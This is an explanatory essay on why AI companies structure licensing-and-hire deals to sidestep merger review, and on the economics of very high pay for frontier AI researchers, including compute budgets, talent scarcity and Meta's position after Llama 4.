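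Because the rule concerns purpose, a company's internal discussion of why it chose a licence could matter as much as the contract. The law firm WilmerHale, apparently with this in mind, advises clients in *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) to consider documenting any decision not to report a deal that would need a filing if it counted as a purchase of assets.

Even when a deal needs no filing, the agencies can investigate and challenge it under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. But they may not hear about the deal until the team has moved.

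### How much time the structure saves

Most merger reviews are short. ICLE calculates that the agencies issued second requests in an average of 2.7% of reported deals between 2004 and 2024. In fiscal 2024, they challenged 34 of 2,031 deals. But significant investigations take nearly a year on average, according to research Hutchinson cites. If a short review takes one month and a long one takes twelve, the average delay is only about 1.3 months.

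A purchase of Groq by Nvidia would not have been a typical case, because Nvidia already dominated the AI chip market. With an even chance of a second request, the expected delay would have been 6.5 months. That is a long time in a field where models go out of date within about a year, and some engineers might have left before the deal closed.

The agencies might also have blocked the purchase. Penguin Random House agreed to buy the rival publisher Simon & Schuster for $2.2 billion in 2020. Nearly two years later a court stopped the deal, and Penguin had to pay the seller, Paramount Global, $200 million. A startup may not survive waiting that long only to have the deal blocked.

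Avoiding government review accounts for only part of the time saved. Kwok says that licensing-and-hire deals can close in a tenth of the time a traditional acquisition takes, and that employees may start their new jobs days later. He adds that even acquisitions far too small to need a filing are slow and stressful for founders. The structure would therefore have some appeal even without the filing rule.

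Hutchinson puts more of the blame on the filing rule. Much of the negotiation over a large acquisition is about who bears the risk that regulators will delay or block it, and the lawyers can skip that part if there is no review. Long reviews have been getting shorter in 2026, according to Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement*, which should make the licensing structure less attractive if avoiding review is the main reason for it.

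### Acquisition or hiring?

Hutchinson argues that these deals give the buyer everything of substance it would have got from an acquisition, namely the people and the right to use the technology. The buyer leaves behind only a legal entity it did not need. The startup can license its technology to others, but the licence is worth much less to them without the founding engineers. The buyer's fee also protects the startup's directors, because investors who have received some money have less reason to sue them for giving the company away.

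Kwok agrees that merger review prompted the structure and says these deals would not exist under a different antitrust regime. But he says they "are in fact hiring," not ordinary acquisitions in disguise. In his view, the older acquihire was the legal fiction, because the buyer purchased a company when it only wanted the staff. AI companies have even less reason to want a startup's existing models and code, which soon go out of date. Once regulators made acquisitions risky, buyers began hiring the teams directly.

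The two accounts are largely compatible. Hutchinson mainly explains why the buyer did not purchase the company, and Kwok why it wanted the team. Avoiding review could save Nvidia several months, but Nvidia would not have paid billions of dollars just to save that time. It must already have wanted Groq's engineers, its technology or both.

The parties chose this form despite the higher tax on a licence payout, presumably because they expected speed and certainty to be worth more than the extra tax.

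Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, provided a rough test of the review explanation in June 2026. "You don't need to do this anymore," he told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, and promised not to hold up lawful deals. Two months later, news broke that Nvidia was paying Poolside $6 billion for a licence. Nvidia may value the speed of these deals for its own sake, or it may not have wanted to rely on Ferguson's promise. It may also have had no use for the whole of Poolside, whose founders wanted to carry on.

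Nvidia also makes ordinary acquisitions. It agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $13 billion, and the Justice Department is reportedly investigating that deal as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. A platform's value lies partly in its users, whom a buyer cannot hire away. This fits Kwok's view that companies use the licensing structure when the team is what they want.

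Hannah Pittock, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, thinks Kwok's description misses the main question for competition law. Antitrust lawyers usually treat hiring as buying an input, like steel or electricity, and see little harm in it. A carmaker that loses an engineer still has its factories and brand. But if a small research team provides nearly all of a startup's ability to compete, a rival that hires the team has removed a competitor. Even if some employees later leave the buyer, the startup does not return.

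Pittock's argument depends on compute and data being available to anyone who can pay. Poolside's experience suggests otherwise, because it had a capable team but could not raise the money for its chips in time. A team without compute may be a weak competitor, and hiring it would then do less harm than she implies. Her point is stronger for startups that already had enough money and chips to continue.

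### What the authorities have done

Britain's merger authority, the CMA, decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger. According to Pittock's summary, the CMA found that the team, its know-how and the licence together gave Microsoft more than it could have got by hiring in the open market, and that at least part of Inflection's business had in effect continued inside Microsoft.

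The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal because Inflection was too small and too early-stage to put much competitive pressure on Microsoft. An outright purchase might well have passed for the same reason. If so, the structure saved Microsoft time and reduced uncertainty in the United States, but Microsoft did not need it to keep regulators from blocking the deal.

In 2024 the US FTC opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft and Inflection had designed their deal to avoid review, and it also looked into Amazon's deal with Adept. US authorities also examined Google's deal with Character.AI. Hutchinson believes the Inflection and Adept inquiries stalled after the change of president in January 2025. That may be right, but the article cited for it dates from August 2024. The Star reported that regulators had not unwound any of these deals by January 2026.

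The European Commission has tried to review more of these deals without changing its own thresholds. According to WilmerHale, the outgoing head of its competition department reportedly said in August 2025 that the Commission was encouraging member states to refer smaller deals of this kind to it.

US officials became more outspoken in 2026. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, warned on 15 January against "creative deal structures" that avoid notification. He also worried that companies might hire people just to keep them from rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". The next day Ferguson said the FTC was starting to examine whether these deals were meant to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He thought no single rule could fit every case, but said the agency might issue guidance.

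On 25 March the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comment on possible changes to the filing rules to address acquihires, "reverse acquihires" (another name for licensing-and-hire deals) and some sales of non-exclusive licences. Gibson Dunn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comment on Potential Modifications to Premerger Notification* (2026) explains that the agencies were already revising their rules because the courts had thrown out a more demanding filing form introduced in 2025. A federal court in Texas had ruled that the agencies failed to show that the form's benefits outweighed its costs. A new filing duty for hiring deals could face the same challenge.

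Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Ron Wyden want faster action on the deals, which they have called "de facto" mergers. Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia about Groq in March 2026, and they also asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate several such deals.

By then, the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq. It opened the inquiry soon after the deal was announced in December 2025 and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a New York Times report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department could seek fines but will probably not try to undo the deal. 许 adds that the department has reached no conclusion and may decide that Nvidia did nothing wrong. The case is also politically sensitive because Groq's investors include 1789 Capital, where the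 president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

Nvidia's spokesperson defended the deal as good for innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers. Stanciuc notes that this does not address whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid scrutiny. The department would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger, even though a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company.

Groq's later history supports both sides. The company still sells cloud computing and has raised new money, including some from Nvidia. But in August 2026 investors valued it at half its pre-deal worth, and it can hardly compete with Nvidia in chip design as it did before.

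### What happens to the staff who stay

A licensing-and-hire deal can make a startup's founders rich while leaving their colleagues with an uncertain future. How much those colleagues receive depends on what the parties negotiate, because the usual protections in shareholder and employment agreements apply to a sale of the company, and legally there has been no sale.

Suppose an engineer has been promised 0.1% of a startup's shares, and half of them have vested when the startup distributes a $1 billion licence fee. The engineer receives about $500,000 before tax for the vested shares. If a buyer had paid $1 billion for the whole company, the engineer would have received the same amount and could usually have earned another $500,000 as the remaining shares vested. After a licensing deal, those unvested shares are in a company that has lost its leaders and paid out much of its cash.

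Many employment agreements contain "double-trigger acceleration", under which unvested shares vest at once if a buyer acquires the company and then dismisses the employee. A licence does not normally count as the first trigger. Kwok thinks employment agreements should explicitly count it as one. He also wants every holder of vested shares to receive part of the payout, as they would in an acquisition.

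The remaining company also needs a real business, because the structure is legal only if the company continues independently. Its new chief executive may have to negotiate its funding and terms at the last minute, when the founders already have other jobs. According to 许, some startups have been reduced almost to shells, while others, such as Groq, have continued to grow.

Merger review would not solve most of these problems. Competition authorities consider how a deal affects competition, so they could approve one that treated the remaining staff badly. Hutchinson proposes contract terms that would let investors veto such a deal or force an auction of the company. These terms are designed for investors, but they could raise the total price, which would also benefit employees with shares. Kwok's acceleration clause would help employees more directly.

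### Should companies have to report these deals?

The main practical argument for a filing duty is that it would give the agencies time to act. Ferguson told MLex that the FTC had become better at discovering the deals early, but that the parties generally believed they did not have to file. Once a deal has closed, it is hard to undo, because a court cannot order researchers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

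ICLE replies that nobody has shown that these deals harm competition. A startup may have had talented staff without being an important competitor, as the CMA found with Inflection. If a licence does eliminate a competitor, the agencies can already sue. ICLE fears that a general filing duty would burden many ordinary licences and hiring decisions. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, also asked the agencies to leave acquihires exempt, although its members have an obvious interest in the outcome.

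Ferguson doubts that AI companies often buy rivals to shut them down. He described the market for large language models as very competitive and said buyers were more likely to want a startup's technology for their own products. He promised to act if he saw documents showing that a company meant to eliminate a threat. But the agencies are unlikely to see such documents unless they investigate, and without a filing they may not know there is anything to investigate.

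ICLE's objection about cost is much weaker against a narrow rule. Suppose companies had to report only when they paid a startup more than $500 million for a licence and hired most of its senior technical staff within a year. Such a rule would probably have covered at most a handful of deals since 2024, and the parties to a billion-dollar deal can afford the paperwork. Avoidance is the harder problem, because companies could redesign their deals to fall just outside the rule, for example by hiring slightly fewer people or spreading the hires over a longer period.

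The effect of these deals on startup employees and investors depends on what the large companies would do instead. If they bought whole startups, all shareholders would be paid on the same terms. But they might recruit the best people and pay the startup nothing, which Kwok considers worse for everyone left behind. Meta's recruitment of individual researchers from OpenAI in 2025 suggests this is a real possibility.

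## Scarce knowledge and large computing budgets as the explanation

Merger review may explain why a company licenses a startup's technology instead of buying the startup, but not why it wants the team so badly. Employers who pay these prices usually say that very few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and that these researchers' pay is small compared with the cost of the compute they use. Neither reason is enough alone, because employers won't pay much for a rare skill that is worth little to them, and even a company with an enormous budget need not pay much for a skill that thousands of people have.

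### What the researchers know

Much of the knowledge is unwritten. Researchers in China call it the "recipe", according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article from the technology outlet 36Kr. The recipe includes how large to make a model, how to mix the training data, which training approach to follow, and many small tricks. Researchers work it out by trial and error, so they also know what failed. The article compares them with engineers in the early semiconductor industry, whose manufacturing know-how was hard to capture fully in patents.

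Some of the most valuable knowledge is about which improvements still work in large models. A change that improves a small model may not help a much larger one, and a company can be sure only by training the larger one. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, or even more than 100 million yuan ($13.9 million), according to 36Kr. Few companies can afford many of these experiments, so few people have seen the results.

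Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give an idea of what it costs to find a recipe. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs for its released models. The rest went on experiments, basic research, artificially generated training data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of R&D compute spending. The OpenAI figures are rough because Epoch AI took the company's total spending from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year.

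A rival that knew everything OpenAI learned from spending the other $4.5 billion could in principle have built the same models for about a tenth of the cost. No single recruit knows all of it, but if one recruit's knowledge let a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget skip 5% of its exploratory spending, the company would save $225 million in a year.

36Kr gives examples of researchers taking knowledge to a new employer. Zhou Chang had led pre-training at Alibaba for multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text, and joined ByteDance in 2024. The article credits this hire with a rapid breakthrough that became the basis of ByteDance's popular Seedance model. Cheng Ye'an moved from Zhipu to Moonshot AI and worked there on training models to write software, Zhipu's speciality. These stories are plausible, but they are successes chosen with hindsight. ByteDance also had a very large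 AI workforce, and nobody knows how long it would have needed to make the same advance without Zhou.

### How many people know it

Eight sources gave Reuters estimates of the number of such researchers, ranging from a few dozen to about a thousand, in a report carried by Gulf Times. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, writes that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. A headhunter told 36Kr that 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training effort. A member of ByteDance's human resources staff said the company's list of targets had a few hundred names when it began recruiting core researchers intensively in 2024.

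None of these figures is a proper count, and they don't all measure the same thing, since leading a pre-training effort is a much rarer job than contributing to one. Recruiters also benefit when their clients believe that talent is scarce. Some of the smallest numbers refer to how a company recruits or how many people it wants to hire, not to the size of the talent pool. Matt Ward, head of recruiting at the coding company Cursor, said that only 50 people in the world could do a given job well, according to 凤凰网's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). He was describing his search method, which is to identify the best candidates and pursue them relentlessly instead of messaging 100 people and interviewing whoever replies. When Zuckerberg spoke of "50 or 70" top researchers in July 2025, he was giving the rough size of the team he wanted to build.

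Counting by job title, on the other hand, gives far too large a number. Meta alone hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a count from LinkedIn profiles cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026). Only a small fraction of them can have received the offers that made the news.

Altman thinks the pool is much larger than his competitors assume. He told CNBC in August 2025 that "many thousands" of people, and probably tens or hundreds of thousands, were capable of this kind of work (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He said some companies had decided to pursue "a few shiny names". Altman was losing staff to Meta at the time and had an obvious reason to play down their importance. But he may well be right, because he meant people who could learn to do the work, while the recruiters mostly meant people who had already done it.

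The difference matters because experience is hard to get. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a top researcher must be a strong software engineer, know several branches of mathematics and be able to apply both on systems with thousands of chips. Universities can teach the first two, but very few can provide the chips. A recruiter quoted in a report summarised by ChinaTechNews said that only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. The number of places where people can gain this experience therefore limits the number of experienced researchers, however many talented people apply.

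High pay does attract newcomers. Sébastien Bubeck, who left Microsoft for OpenAI, told Reuters that talent was flowing in from every field and that some excellent mathematicians had joined his team. The data firm Zeki Data found that Anthropic had been hiring people with backgrounds in theoretical physics. If these newcomers need only a year or two on a large cluster to become fully productive, the shortage should ease fairly quickly.

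### Small differences in ability, large differences in pay

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) is the standard economic explanation of why a few performers earn far more than rivals who are nearly as good. Listeners don't consider several mediocre concerts a substitute for one excellent one, and recording and broadcasting let the best performer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. A slightly better singer can therefore win a much larger share of the market, and earnings rise much faster than talent. Rosen applied similar reasoning to professional services. If a company is fighting a $30 million lawsuit, a lawyer who raises its chance of winning by only two percentage points is worth an extra $600,000, so it would be rash to economise on lawyers.

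A large computing budget makes a top AI researcher more valuable, much as a large audience does for a top performer. Once a researcher finds a better training method, the company can use it on all its chips at almost no extra cost. Ten average researchers may never find the improvement that one excellent researcher would.

Suppose two companies are bidding for the best researcher in the field. Company A spends $10 billion a year on research compute, and Company B spends $5 billion. The researcher would make either company's compute 3% more productive. Many other researchers could make it 2% more productive for $5 million a year each.

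For Company A, the best researcher is worth $100 million a year more than any of the others, which is 1% of $10 billion. For Company B, the difference is $50 million. Company B will therefore bid up to $55 million, and Company A can win by offering slightly more. The best researcher then earns about 11 times as much as the others. Yet Company A's output is only about 1% higher than it would be with anyone else, because its compute does the work of $10.3 billion instead of $10.2 billion.

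The losing bidder largely determines the price. If Company B's budget doubles, the best researcher's pay rises to about $105 million with no change in ability. If there are three equally good researchers and each company wants only one, the one neither company hires will offer to work for less, and pay will fall towards $5 million. High pay therefore depends on both large budgets and scarcity.

This also means that a very large pay package is not evidence of very large differences in ability. In 2023 Altman wrote of "10,000x" researchers, exaggerating an old saying that the best programmers are ten times as good as average ones. The Reuters report that quotes him gives no sign that anyone has measured such a ratio, and bidding between firms could produce these packages even if the real ratio were much smaller.

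### Pay beside the cost of compute

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the employers' case in a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). He said that even a 1% or 5% efficiency gain in running the company's models for customers would be worth "an incredible amount of money", and that paying someone $100 million over four years was "actually pretty cheap compared to the value created". He put the industry's capital spending at around $300 billion a year and said it was roughly doubling annually.

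Mann's arithmetic holds, though a 1% saving would only just have covered the researcher's pay. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025, so a 1% saving would have been worth $27 million a year, compared with $25 million a year for the researcher. A 5% saving would have been worth $135 million. Anthropic's costs have since risen sharply, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. 1% of that quarter's bill is nearly $100 million.

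Zuckerberg made a similar argument to The Information in the same month. Siegler quotes him in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory* as saying that a company planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should "do whatever it takes" to get the best people. He also wanted a small team whose members could "fit the whole thing in their head". A small team makes high pay easier to afford. Paying 70 people $50 million a year each would cost $3.5 billion, about 5% of Meta's capital spending in 2025. The Information also reported that recruitment spending was "actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres.

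Altman, who was competing with Meta for the same people, broadly agreed. He told CNBC that the intense market might last, given the economic value these researchers created and companies' spending on compute. He described the high offers as a bet that there were "a handful of algorithmic ideas" left to discover on the way to superintelligence, and a "medium-sized handful of people who can figure them out".

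The companies can afford these packages because they are small compared with spending on compute. That does not show the packages are worth buying, since a useless $200 million purchase would also be small beside the cost of Meta's data centres. To justify the price, a researcher has to increase the productivity of the compute by enough, and for long enough, to cover the cost of the package.

### What a $200 million researcher would have to achieve

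A simple formula gives the value of a hire:

**value = efficiency gain × yearly compute budget × years before the company would have found the gain anyway**

If a company's existing staff would have made the same discovery in six months, the recruit has given the company only a six-month head start.

The newsletter SemiAnalysis put the typical offer to recruits for Meta's superintelligence team at $200 million over four years, or $50 million a year. Meta disputed many such reports, but the figure serves as an example. The table shows how large an efficiency gain would repay the offer if the gain lasted all four years and the computing budget stayed the same.

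| Compute budget | Yearly spending | Gain needed to repay $50m a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, R&D compute, year to September 2025 | $141m | 35% | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, R&D compute, 2025 | $4.1bn | 1.2% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, R&D compute, 2024 | $5bn | 1% | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, R&D compute, 2025 (projected) | $9bn | 0.6% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, all compute, 2026 (commitment) | $50bn | 0.1% | Epoch AI |
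| Meta, capital spending, 2025 | About $70bn | 0.07% | Gerut |
| Meta, capital spending, 2026 (forecast) | $135bn to $145bn | 0.04% | Gerut |

The Meta figures come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). On a budget of $70 billion, a gain of about 0.07% would justify the package, and the company would struggle to measure a gain that small. On $5 billion, the researcher must deliver 1%, which is a real but not extraordinary achievement. At MiniMax, the same package would make no sense. An offer of 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year would require a gain of about 2% on MiniMax's budget. This may help explain why pay is lower at China's smaller AI companies.

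The gain is worth much less if it doesn't last. Suppose a researcher makes $5 billion of yearly compute 5% more productive, but the company would have found the same improvement within six months. The gain is then worth $125 million (5% × $5 billion × 0.5), which is $75 million less than the package. To break even, the company would need a lead of almost ten months. A researcher who made two separate discoveries of this size during the four years would be worth $250 million, more than the package costs. The package therefore makes much more sense for someone who can keep finding improvements than for someone who brings one trick from a former employer.

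The formula also leaves out some benefits, since a better model can bring in revenue as well as save compute. Meta made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024, and Avi Goldfarb, who studies AI at the University of Toronto's business school, told The Washington Post that someone who could raise such numbers by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. He added that "it's not obvious that they're being over- or underpaid", because nobody knows how transformative AI will be. It is also unclear whether one company will win the whole market. If several can prosper, falling a few months behind hurts each of them less.

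A famous recruit may also attract others. Amy Anton, a recruiter at Lightspeed Venture Partners who previously worked for DeepMind, compared this with a football team signing a star quarterback. But she warned that a "trophy case of researchers" doesn't necessarily make a good team, and that public bidding can make existing staff feel undervalued.

### Which compute budget to use

The most favourable versions of the argument use capital spending, which greatly overstates the compute available for research. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that will last several years. It also supports Meta's core business, including advertising and social media. Meta said in its results for 2025 that both this business and its superintelligence laboratory would drive the growth in its capital spending in 2026. Epoch AI found that most AI compute across the industry probably does not go to frontier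 developers.

Suppose what Meta bought with $70 billion lasts five years and a third of it goes to frontier research. It would then provide about $4.7 billion of research compute a year, and the gain needed to cover the researcher's pay would rise from 0.07% to about 1.1%. Meta hasn't published the real share, and equipment bought in other years would add to the total. Still, around $5 billion may be a fairer budget to use in this calculation for Meta in 2025 than $70 billion.

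Counting only research compute can also exclude too much. Mann's example was about serving customers, and an improvement that makes a model cheaper to run saves money wherever the company uses it. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, this could be worth more than any saving in research. The right budget to count therefore depends on what the recruit improves, since an expert in making models run cheaply affects a different part of compute spending than someone who chooses the training data.

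Even with the smaller budget, the argument holds up reasonably well for the largest companies, because they need gains of around 1% rather than 20%. The harder problem is predicting which researchers will deliver those gains.

### Who deserves the credit

Large teams build frontier models, and it is often impossible to tell how much any one member contributed. Suppose two researchers together find an improvement worth $250 million a year, and neither could have found it alone. Each can truthfully say that the company would have lost $250 million a year without them. If the company pays each of them that amount, it will spend $500 million a year on an improvement worth $250 million.

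Rival employers also struggle to judge a researcher's contribution, and they have less information than the current employer. They can see that a researcher worked on a successful model, but the success may have depended on colleagues, better data or a larger computing cluster. The researcher may therefore be worth less to a new employer than to the old one.

Some employers avoid depending on any one person. ByteDance's model unit, Seed, deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in important research areas, an employee told 36Kr, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. The employee said that even a departure from a core post had no noticeable effect at ByteDance. That claim may be bravado, but keeping duplicate teams is a sensible precaution for a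 large company. It also weakens the claim that a single researcher can determine whether a model succeeds or fails.

### How the knowledge leaks

A company would probably have found an improvement soon anyway, because secrets spread quickly in this field. Denain and Wu note that researchers publish papers and exchange rumours, competitors study how a finished model behaves, and some train their own models on its answers. Just knowing that something is possible also helps a rival work out where to look.

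Companies that learn from the leaders in these ways should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up more of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share of 22.6%, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% mostly doesn't. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

A firm can also lose knowledge before a researcher leaves. Some candidates describe their team's methods during job interviews, and 36Kr calls interviews the most frequent source of leaked technical details. Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

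Companies hire AI researchers partly because they hope to use what the recruits learned elsewhere, but a recruit is worth less once that knowledge spreads. 36Kr compares the researchers with chefs who know a secret recipe. When the first chef moves, a second restaurant can make the dish, and after several moves nobody will pay extra for it. A company that pays $200 million for a researcher may find a year later that its competitors got the same knowledge from a less expensive recruit or from a paper.

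### The winner's curse

Uncertainty about a researcher's value also tends to raise the price. Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million a year to any of five companies, but none of them knows this. Their estimates are $30 million, $40 million, $50 million, $60 million and $70 million, which are right on average. But the most optimistic company wins the auction, pays just over $60 million to beat the next bidder, and loses about $10 million a year. Economists call this the winner's curse.

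Bidders can avoid the winner's curse by offering less than their own estimate, but a chief executive who believes that superintelligence may arrive within three years, as Zuckerberg said he did in 2025, may be unwilling to risk being outbid. The curse is also weaker when a researcher is worth more to one company than to another. In the earlier auction, Company A could outbid Company B without overpaying because it had twice as much compute.

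A researcher's current employer is usually the best-informed bidder because it has seen the work firsthand. If it doesn't match an outside offer, it may be short of money or know that the researcher is worth less than outsiders think. OpenAI reportedly matched or countered some of Meta's offers but not others. The people who left may therefore have been, on average, those OpenAI least wanted to keep, although some may have left for reasons a counter-offer couldn't address.

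### Do people or chips limit progress?

The case for very high pay is strongest if good researchers are the bottleneck in AI progress. Even if chips are the bottleneck, spending the money on chips instead would add relatively few for a company that already has hundreds of thousands. At $2 an hour, roughly the market price that Epoch AI used for one of Nvidia's H100 chips, $50 million a year would rent about 2,850 of them full-time.

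The two bottlenecks are connected, because scarce compute makes researchers who are better at choosing experiments more valuable. An extra researcher of ordinary ability adds little when everyone is already waiting for the same chips. Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a year at $50 million each, and 10 of them produce something useful. A new research leader raises that to 11. At its old success rate, the company would have needed 10 more experiments to get the extra result, at a cost of $500 million.

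This fits Zuckerberg's stated aim of a small team with as much compute as possible for each person. He told The Information that new recruits asked for "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (the chips used for AI). Noam Brown, a researcher known for work on mathematical and scientific reasoning, told Reuters that he joined OpenAI because it would put people and compute behind his ideas, even though it was not his best financial offer. A headhunter quoted by 36Kr said that, for employers, compute and data go to waste without the right people.

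These statements come from people in the market and don't measure what limits progress. Denain and Wu's figures are more informative because they show that most R&D compute goes on something other than final training runs, where good judgement could save plenty of money. But the figures don't show how much of the exploration was wasted or whether a better researcher could have avoided the waste. Poolside is a warning against overrating talent, since its capable team could not compensate for losing its cluster.

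### How long the premium can last

The skills that companies pay for may go out of date almost as quickly as the models. However, Kwok argues on Kwokchain that what people learned from training one generation of models may be essential for working with the next. This is probably true of general judgement, such as knowing when to distrust a small experiment, but less likely to be true of a particular recipe, especially if the industry changes its methods.

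宁 describes the highest pay as a "bottleneck premium" attached to whatever task currently holds companies back. If the bottleneck moves, the premium moves with it, even if the people who did the old task are as able as before. Recruiters in China already see such a shift. They told ChinaTechNews's source that work on general-purpose models was cooling while demand for commercial applications was exploding. But the shift hasn't yet brought down pay at the top.

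The premium also depends on the buyers' finances. Analysts expected technology companies' capital spending to grow from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta could fund its data centres from its own cash flow. In the third quarter of 2026 its free cash flow, the money left after investment, was negative $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. If companies have to cut their compute budgets, the formula implies that a researcher's value will fall in proportion. A chip shortage, by contrast, would give companies more reason to pay researchers who can make better use of the compute they already have.

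AI itself may soon affect researchers' pay more than any of this. Mann said in July 2025 that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing about 95% of the code in the company's software engineering, and that he was "not immune to job replacement either". Axios reported in August 2026 that some researchers think they have limited time to earn a premium, because AI systems will eventually do more of the work of improving models. This gives them a reason to ask for as much as possible now. The prospect may also be changing what they work on. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left the startup in the summer of 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

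Automation could raise or lower pay. AI systems can search for the same improvement a researcher would bring, so the company would find it sooner anyway. If that time fell from six months to one, the 5% gain on a $5 billion budget would be worth about $21 million instead of $125 million. The compute budget would have to grow sixfold to offset this, which would take about 20 months if it roughly tripled each year, as OpenAI's compute spending has recently.

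On the other hand, a person who directs thousands of AI agents controls far more research than one who runs a few experiments personally. As long as people remain better than AI at judging what to try, a small advantage in judgement will affect more work and be worth more. Rosen's model would then predict even greater inequality, with enormous pay for a few research leaders and much less for the people who used to run their experiments. If AI becomes better at choosing the experiments, the leaders will lose their premium too.

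Mann expected demand for people to remain strong for a while. When new employees asked why Anthropic had hired them if AI was going to replace everyone, the answer was that the next couple of years were critical and AI could not yet fully replace them. A company that believes this may be rational to pay a lot for a short period of work. But it should be reluctant to guarantee high pay for six years, while a researcher who expects the premium to disappear should want that guarantee.

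### Similar budgets, different offers

Companies with similar budgets don't seem to make similar offers, as they should if scarcity and compute were the whole explanation. Google could afford to match Meta, as Siegler points out, and its income is more diversified. Yet before Meta's campaign, Reuters reported top packages at Google DeepMind of $20 million a year, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for a typical Meta offer. Some of the gap may reflect rising pay, since the reports date from different months. But Anthropic also refused to match Meta's pay, according to 宁, and still expanded its research staff rapidly.

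Researchers may have demanded more to join Meta than to join a company whose models they already admired. Meta may also have needed them more. Siegler notes that most of the people Meta wanted worked elsewhere and that it was "coming from behind".

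## Gaps in AI capability as the explanation

A company that has fallen behind, as Meta has, may need recruits more than its rivals do, and may have to pay them extra to leave a stronger employer.

Suppose ten people at the leading company know how to train a new kind of model, and nobody at a lagging company does. If one of the ten leaves, the leader loses only $10 million a year, because the other nine can do most of the work. The same person is worth $60 million a year to the laggard. If the researcher wants an extra $15 million a year to move, the laggard can win by offering just over $25 million. A second laggard with the same gap could push the price towards $60 million.

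If gaps in AI capability drive pay, lagging companies should make the largest offers, and they should hire people who have already built what they lack. A company with excellent models may still lack the ability to turn them into products that people want.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, were a success in 2023 and 2024. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely seen as a flop, according to *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025).

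Maverick, the larger of the two models Meta released, initially ranked second on LMArena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned to please voters, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard version later ranked 32nd. Results on other measures were mixed.

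| Measure, April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, tuned version | 2nd | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first |
| LMArena, tuned version, adjusted for style | 5th | |
| LMArena, standard version | 32nd | |
| Artificial Analysis index of seven tests | 49 points | DeepSeek V3 scored 53 |
| Fiction.live test of understanding long stories | 28.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6% |
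| Epoch AI index | 15th of 101 | |

The 32nd place probably makes Maverick look worse than it was. The Decoder notes that score differences on LMArena were often small, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the model's rank as 15th of 101, which is respectable for a free model.

The Artificial Analysis comparison, on the other hand, probably overstates Meta's position. It seems to have left out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers had all released such models, but Meta had not, according to Fortune (2025). Meta was also somewhat behind in ordinary models and had repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

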